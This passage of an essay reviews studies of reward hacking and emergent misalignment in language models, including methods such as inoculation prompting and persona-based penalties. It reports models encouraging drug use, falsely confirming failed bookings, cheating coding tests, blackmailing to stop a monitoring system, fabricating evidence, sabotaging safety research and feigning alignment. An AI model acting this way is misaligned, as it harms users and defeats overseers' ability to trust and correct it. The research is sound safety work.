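Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users as a reward. They chose situations in which these ratings could reward the wrong behavior. Some users wanted support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Others asked for help with a booking but could not see that the booking tool had failed.

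Before training, Llama 3 8B handled most of these conversations well. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

In a later version of the experiment, only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement of a harmful urge. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else suitable advice. A short description of each user showed the model who was easily swayed, but other differences between the two groups had the same effect.

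Even such a rare group can matter in training. Suppose suitable advice earns +1 from most users and −1 from the susceptible 2 per cent, while encouragement earns the reverse. Giving everyone suitable advice earns an average of 0.96, and encouraging everyone earns −0.96. A model that can tell the groups apart and encourages only the susceptible users earns 1. This is only 0.04 more than giving everyone suitable advice, but the reward in conversations with susceptible users rises by 2, so training strongly influences how the model behaves in them.

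The harmful behaviour carried over to topics outside the training conversations, and often to other kinds of conversation, but the trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When 2 per cent of the users in training were susceptible, Williams and colleagues found no difference on these tests, whose questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

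Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Adding ordinary safety training did little to stop the model from encouraging harmful urges, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

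The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, not how common they are. The conversations also had only one or two exchanges, and training over as many as ten was too unstable to be informative. The results therefore provide little evidence about an assistant that influences someone over months.

### From faulty tests to wider misconduct

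Both experiments rewarded models for pleasing people. In programming, the reward often comes from an automatic test, and a model can hack that reward by passing the test without solving the problem. Researchers have asked whether a model that learns to do this also behaves badly in situations unrelated to programming. They call this spread of bad behavior from narrow training "emergent misalignment".

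In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that cheating learned in training can spread to other misconduct. According to Jose and Stastny in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), their models learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning, then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and feigned agreement with the aims of their training. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues found that misconduct can also spread when a model learns from demonstrations of reward hacking on harmless tasks.

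Jose and Stastny repeated the Anthropic experiment on a smaller scale with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which a correct program would fail, and rewarded it for passing them. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran or writing the expected answers into the code.

The researchers then observed the model in unrelated situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In another, it was a trading assistant that would gain influence if a human colleague broke the rules, and it could fabricate evidence of a violation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated further conversations from 101 outlines and judged the model's conduct.

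Jose and Stastny averaged the results into a misconduct score. In the five training runs that produced cheating, the score rose at about the time the cheating began and ended between 0.25 and 0.36, although nothing in the reward concerned blackmail or false accusations. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such rise.

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with four openly available models, which had between 7 and 120 billion parameters, and found a weaker effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that the models consistently cheated on tests, but that wider misconduct appeared only in some models and some runs.

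There are at least two explanations for the spread. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model that practises shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and can then exploit other evaluators too. Marks and colleagues propose a persona account, in which rewarding cheating makes the model more like the kind of character who cheats. Changing the instructions can help to distinguish between the two explanations.

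### The same reward under different instructions

In inoculation prompting, a trainer tells the model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable or even required, and removes the instruction afterwards. Jose and Stastny told some copies of their model that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. These copies still learned to cheat, but they behaved about as well in the unrelated situations as models that had never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same at Anthropic, where inoculation was the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

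The reward was the same with and without the permission, because it depended only on whether the program passed the tests. The difference lies in the gradient g, the direction in which the policy-gradient update moves the model to make a rewarded reply more likely. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces the reply, but g also depends on the prompt, so changing the prompt can change what the model learns even if the reply and its reward stay the same.

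Suppose that a rewarded hack works like evidence about character, as in the example of the mentor and the flatterer, and that the starting probabilities are 80 per cent for an honest programmer and 20 per cent for a cheat. Without permission to hack, the honest programmer hacks a test in 10 per cent of cases and the cheat in 90 per cent, so a hack raises the probability of the cheat to 69 per cent, as before. With permission, the honest programmer also hacks the test in 90 per cent of cases, because hacking it is now the task. The hack is then no evidence about character, and the probability of the cheat stays at 20 per cent.

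A permissive instruction can also leave less for the model to learn. In a toy model with two possible replies, the size of g is 1 − p, where p is the current probability of the rewarded reply. If the model rarely cheats, so that p is 0.05, g is 0.95. If an instruction to cheat raises p to 0.9, g falls to 0.1. In another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction reduces the pressure on the model to show the behaviour in general, so it may learn to show it only when something in the context calls for it.

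Wang and colleagues' explanation does not easily account for the success of inoculation. The inoculated models practised exploiting a faulty evaluator yet did not behave worse elsewhere. But the instructions had hinted at how to cheat, so the models may not have needed to learn much about evaluators in general.

### How exact the instruction has to be

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method with supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers and is not rewarded for its own attempts. They trained Qwen2 7B on programs that passed a visible test but did not solve the general problem. When the training instructions asked for such programs, the model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less than a copy trained without the request. With two of the four instructions tried, it solved more problems than before training,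 although every training example was a cheat. It could still learn the language and format of the programs from these examples.

Their experiment on sycophancy is closer to the shopkeeper's case. They trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user always proposed the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, and the assistant praised the user and confirmed the answer. After this training, the model also tended to confirm wrong answers.

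Telling the model during training that the user was correct usually reduced this false agreement. Telling it to praise the user mostly did not, although it did make the model less effusive later. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective.

Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that most strongly drew out a fault before training tended to best prevent the model from learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four comparisons. Developers can use this to choose an instruction, but they must first know which fault the model would learn from training. For example, a developer who expects the model to learn to praise too much, and so asks for praise in the training instructions, may not prevent it from learning false agreement.

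Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before the coding tasks, without giving it any special instruction during them. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably, continued to do so when challenged, and judged its own cheating more leniently. After it learned to cheat for reward, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than those of every model not trained on the documents.

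In another test, the researchers wrote documents that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a connection that the original model did not make. After training on these documents and learning to cheat, the model appealed to consequences more often when answering ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than replace an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model, and more documents might have replaced the old association. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to rely on asking an assistant what it values, because this model's stated opinion of reward hacking did not predict how learning to cheat would change it.

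### When a habit spreads beyond its setting

Developers often train a model to play a particular role. OpenAI once rewarded creature metaphors in a chatbot with a nerdy personality, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations where they did not belong. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from this case and asked when a habit stays in the role where the model learned it.

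They trained 120 copies of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each copy learned one of four habits under one of 15 instructions, most of which described a character. The habits were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users and hacking tests. The researchers measured how narrowly each habit stayed in its setting with

Δ(s) = B(s; s) − average of B(s′; s)

B(s′; s) is how often the habit appears under instruction s′ after training under instruction s. The average covers the instructions not used in training. For example, one Qwen model learned to mention goblins under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". It mentioned them in 56.0 per cent of replies under that instruction and in an average of 39.4 per cent under the others, so Δ was 16.6 points. When the habit was hacking tests, the rates were 69.0 and 69.5 per cent, so the habit had spread fully to the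 other instructions.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default character that influences all its other roles. On this account, a habit trained in a role close to the default spreads because the training changes this shared character, while training in a distant role mostly changes that role. They measured distance before training by comparing the model's internal activity with and without each instruction. Habits trained in more distant roles tended to stay narrower, with average correlations between distance and narrowness of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

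The correlation could have another cause, so the researchers also changed the distance. They trained a model in the role of a playful mentor to answer ordinary web texts as the default character would, then taught it to hack tests in that role. Δ fell from 18.5 points to −0.1. When the mentor instead learned to answer like a character with amnesia, Δ fell only to 10.3. This supports their account, although the size of the effect varied with the habit.

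The result is relevant to the optional well-being mode that Anderson and colleagues propose. If a developer rewarded candour only in a coach character very different from the ordinary assistant, the ordinary assistant might not become more candid. Rewarding flattery in a character similar to the ordinary assistant might lead the assistant to flatter users who never chose that character.

Zhao and colleagues used their account to design a remedy for reward hacking. It adds a penalty to the usual quantity that training tries to reduce:

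total loss = reinforcement learning loss + w × D

D measures how far the model's replies without special instructions have moved from those of the original model, and w sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers tested this method on programming problems with a faulty grader that let the model supply its own test. They trained most models with an instruction to act as a programmer, but the inoculated ones with an instruction that favoured hacking. The table gives the average results.

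| Training | Correct solutions as a programmer | Hacking as a programmer | Hacking with no special instruction | Hacking when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% | 41.8% | 53.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 23.3% | 39.1% |
| New penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

After ordinary training, the model kept hacking even when directly told not to. The new penalty almost eliminated the hacking and kept most of the gain in correct solutions. A more common penalty, which keeps replies in the training role itself close to the original model's, also prevented hacking but allowed less improvement.

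Inoculation worked poorly here, and its results varied widely between runs. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), by contrast, two small Qwen models cheated in nearly all cases when given a permissive instruction and almost never after it was removed. Jose and Stastny measured whether cheating led to blackmail and other misconduct, not whether the model went on cheating, so neither result contradicts theirs. Inoculation may prevent the wider misconduct without reliably stopping the cheating.

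### Rewarding good conduct

Rewarding bad conduct in one kind of task can make a model behave worse elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested at OpenAI whether rewarding good conduct can make a model behave better elsewhere. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about serious harm and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that made these traits hard to show, in fields such as health, education and law. Each conversation came with criteria for a good reply, and the model being trained was rewarded for meeting them.

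These conversations made up 5 per cent of the training data, and the rest was ordinary. The researchers compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training on ordinary data only. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other teams had built independently, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

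Another model received its special training only in conversations about health, yet it did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On impossible programming tasks, for example, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

In the most informative comparison, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of the original criteria. The model improved significantly on none of ten representative tests, compared with seven under the original criteria. The choice of what to reward can therefore make a large difference, although reward alone does not determine what a model learns, as inoculation shows.

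Some of the improvement came from caution. The specially trained model refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the tests of good conduct, while the comparison model refused 13.2 per cent. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But when the researchers looked only at questions both models answered, the specially trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The model might also have learned to recognise tests. To check for this, the researchers looked at 16 tests based on real conversations with users. The model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The improvement is therefore less likely to be confined to artificial questions, but the model's motive remains unclear, because an assistant that cared about users and one that had learned what graders like could both have produced these results.

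### Later well-being as a reward

The OpenAI experiment comes close to rewarding well-being, because some of its criteria concern people's long-term interests. The score on a test of unhealthy emotional reliance on the assistant improved from 0.825 to 1.000. But graders judged the replies, and nobody followed users to see whether their lives had improved. None of the models in these experiments learned from what real people thought of the advice months later. Liang and colleagues' hindsight training, which improved truthfulness outside its training tasks, used the outcomes of simulated purchases.

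Most of the models were also far smaller than those that people now use. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, explain that outsiders can't retrain the most capable models under controlled conditions because they are too expensive and their makers restrict access to them. They therefore used small grid games in which the model sees one reward while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designer wanted. Training models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and the hidden score. The models were already competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, and they settled on it before they discovered a safer one.

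The games also show that an observer can easily mistake an accident for a good motive. In one game, the model could resist being switched off or allow it. A large Qwen model scored very well on the hidden measure because it did not resist. Its written reasoning showed that it thought the off switch was an object to collect and walked into it on purpose.

Suppose a developer rewarded an assistant based on the shopkeeper's verdict after six months and wanted to know what the assistant had learned to pursue. The test would need situations in which serving people and pleasing them lead to different actions, as well as evidence beyond what people say. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising what a model wrote about taking shortcuts had changed what it wrote more than what it did. A reward for reported satisfaction could similarly change people's reports more than their lives, so the developer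 would have to check the shopkeeper's savings as well as the rating.
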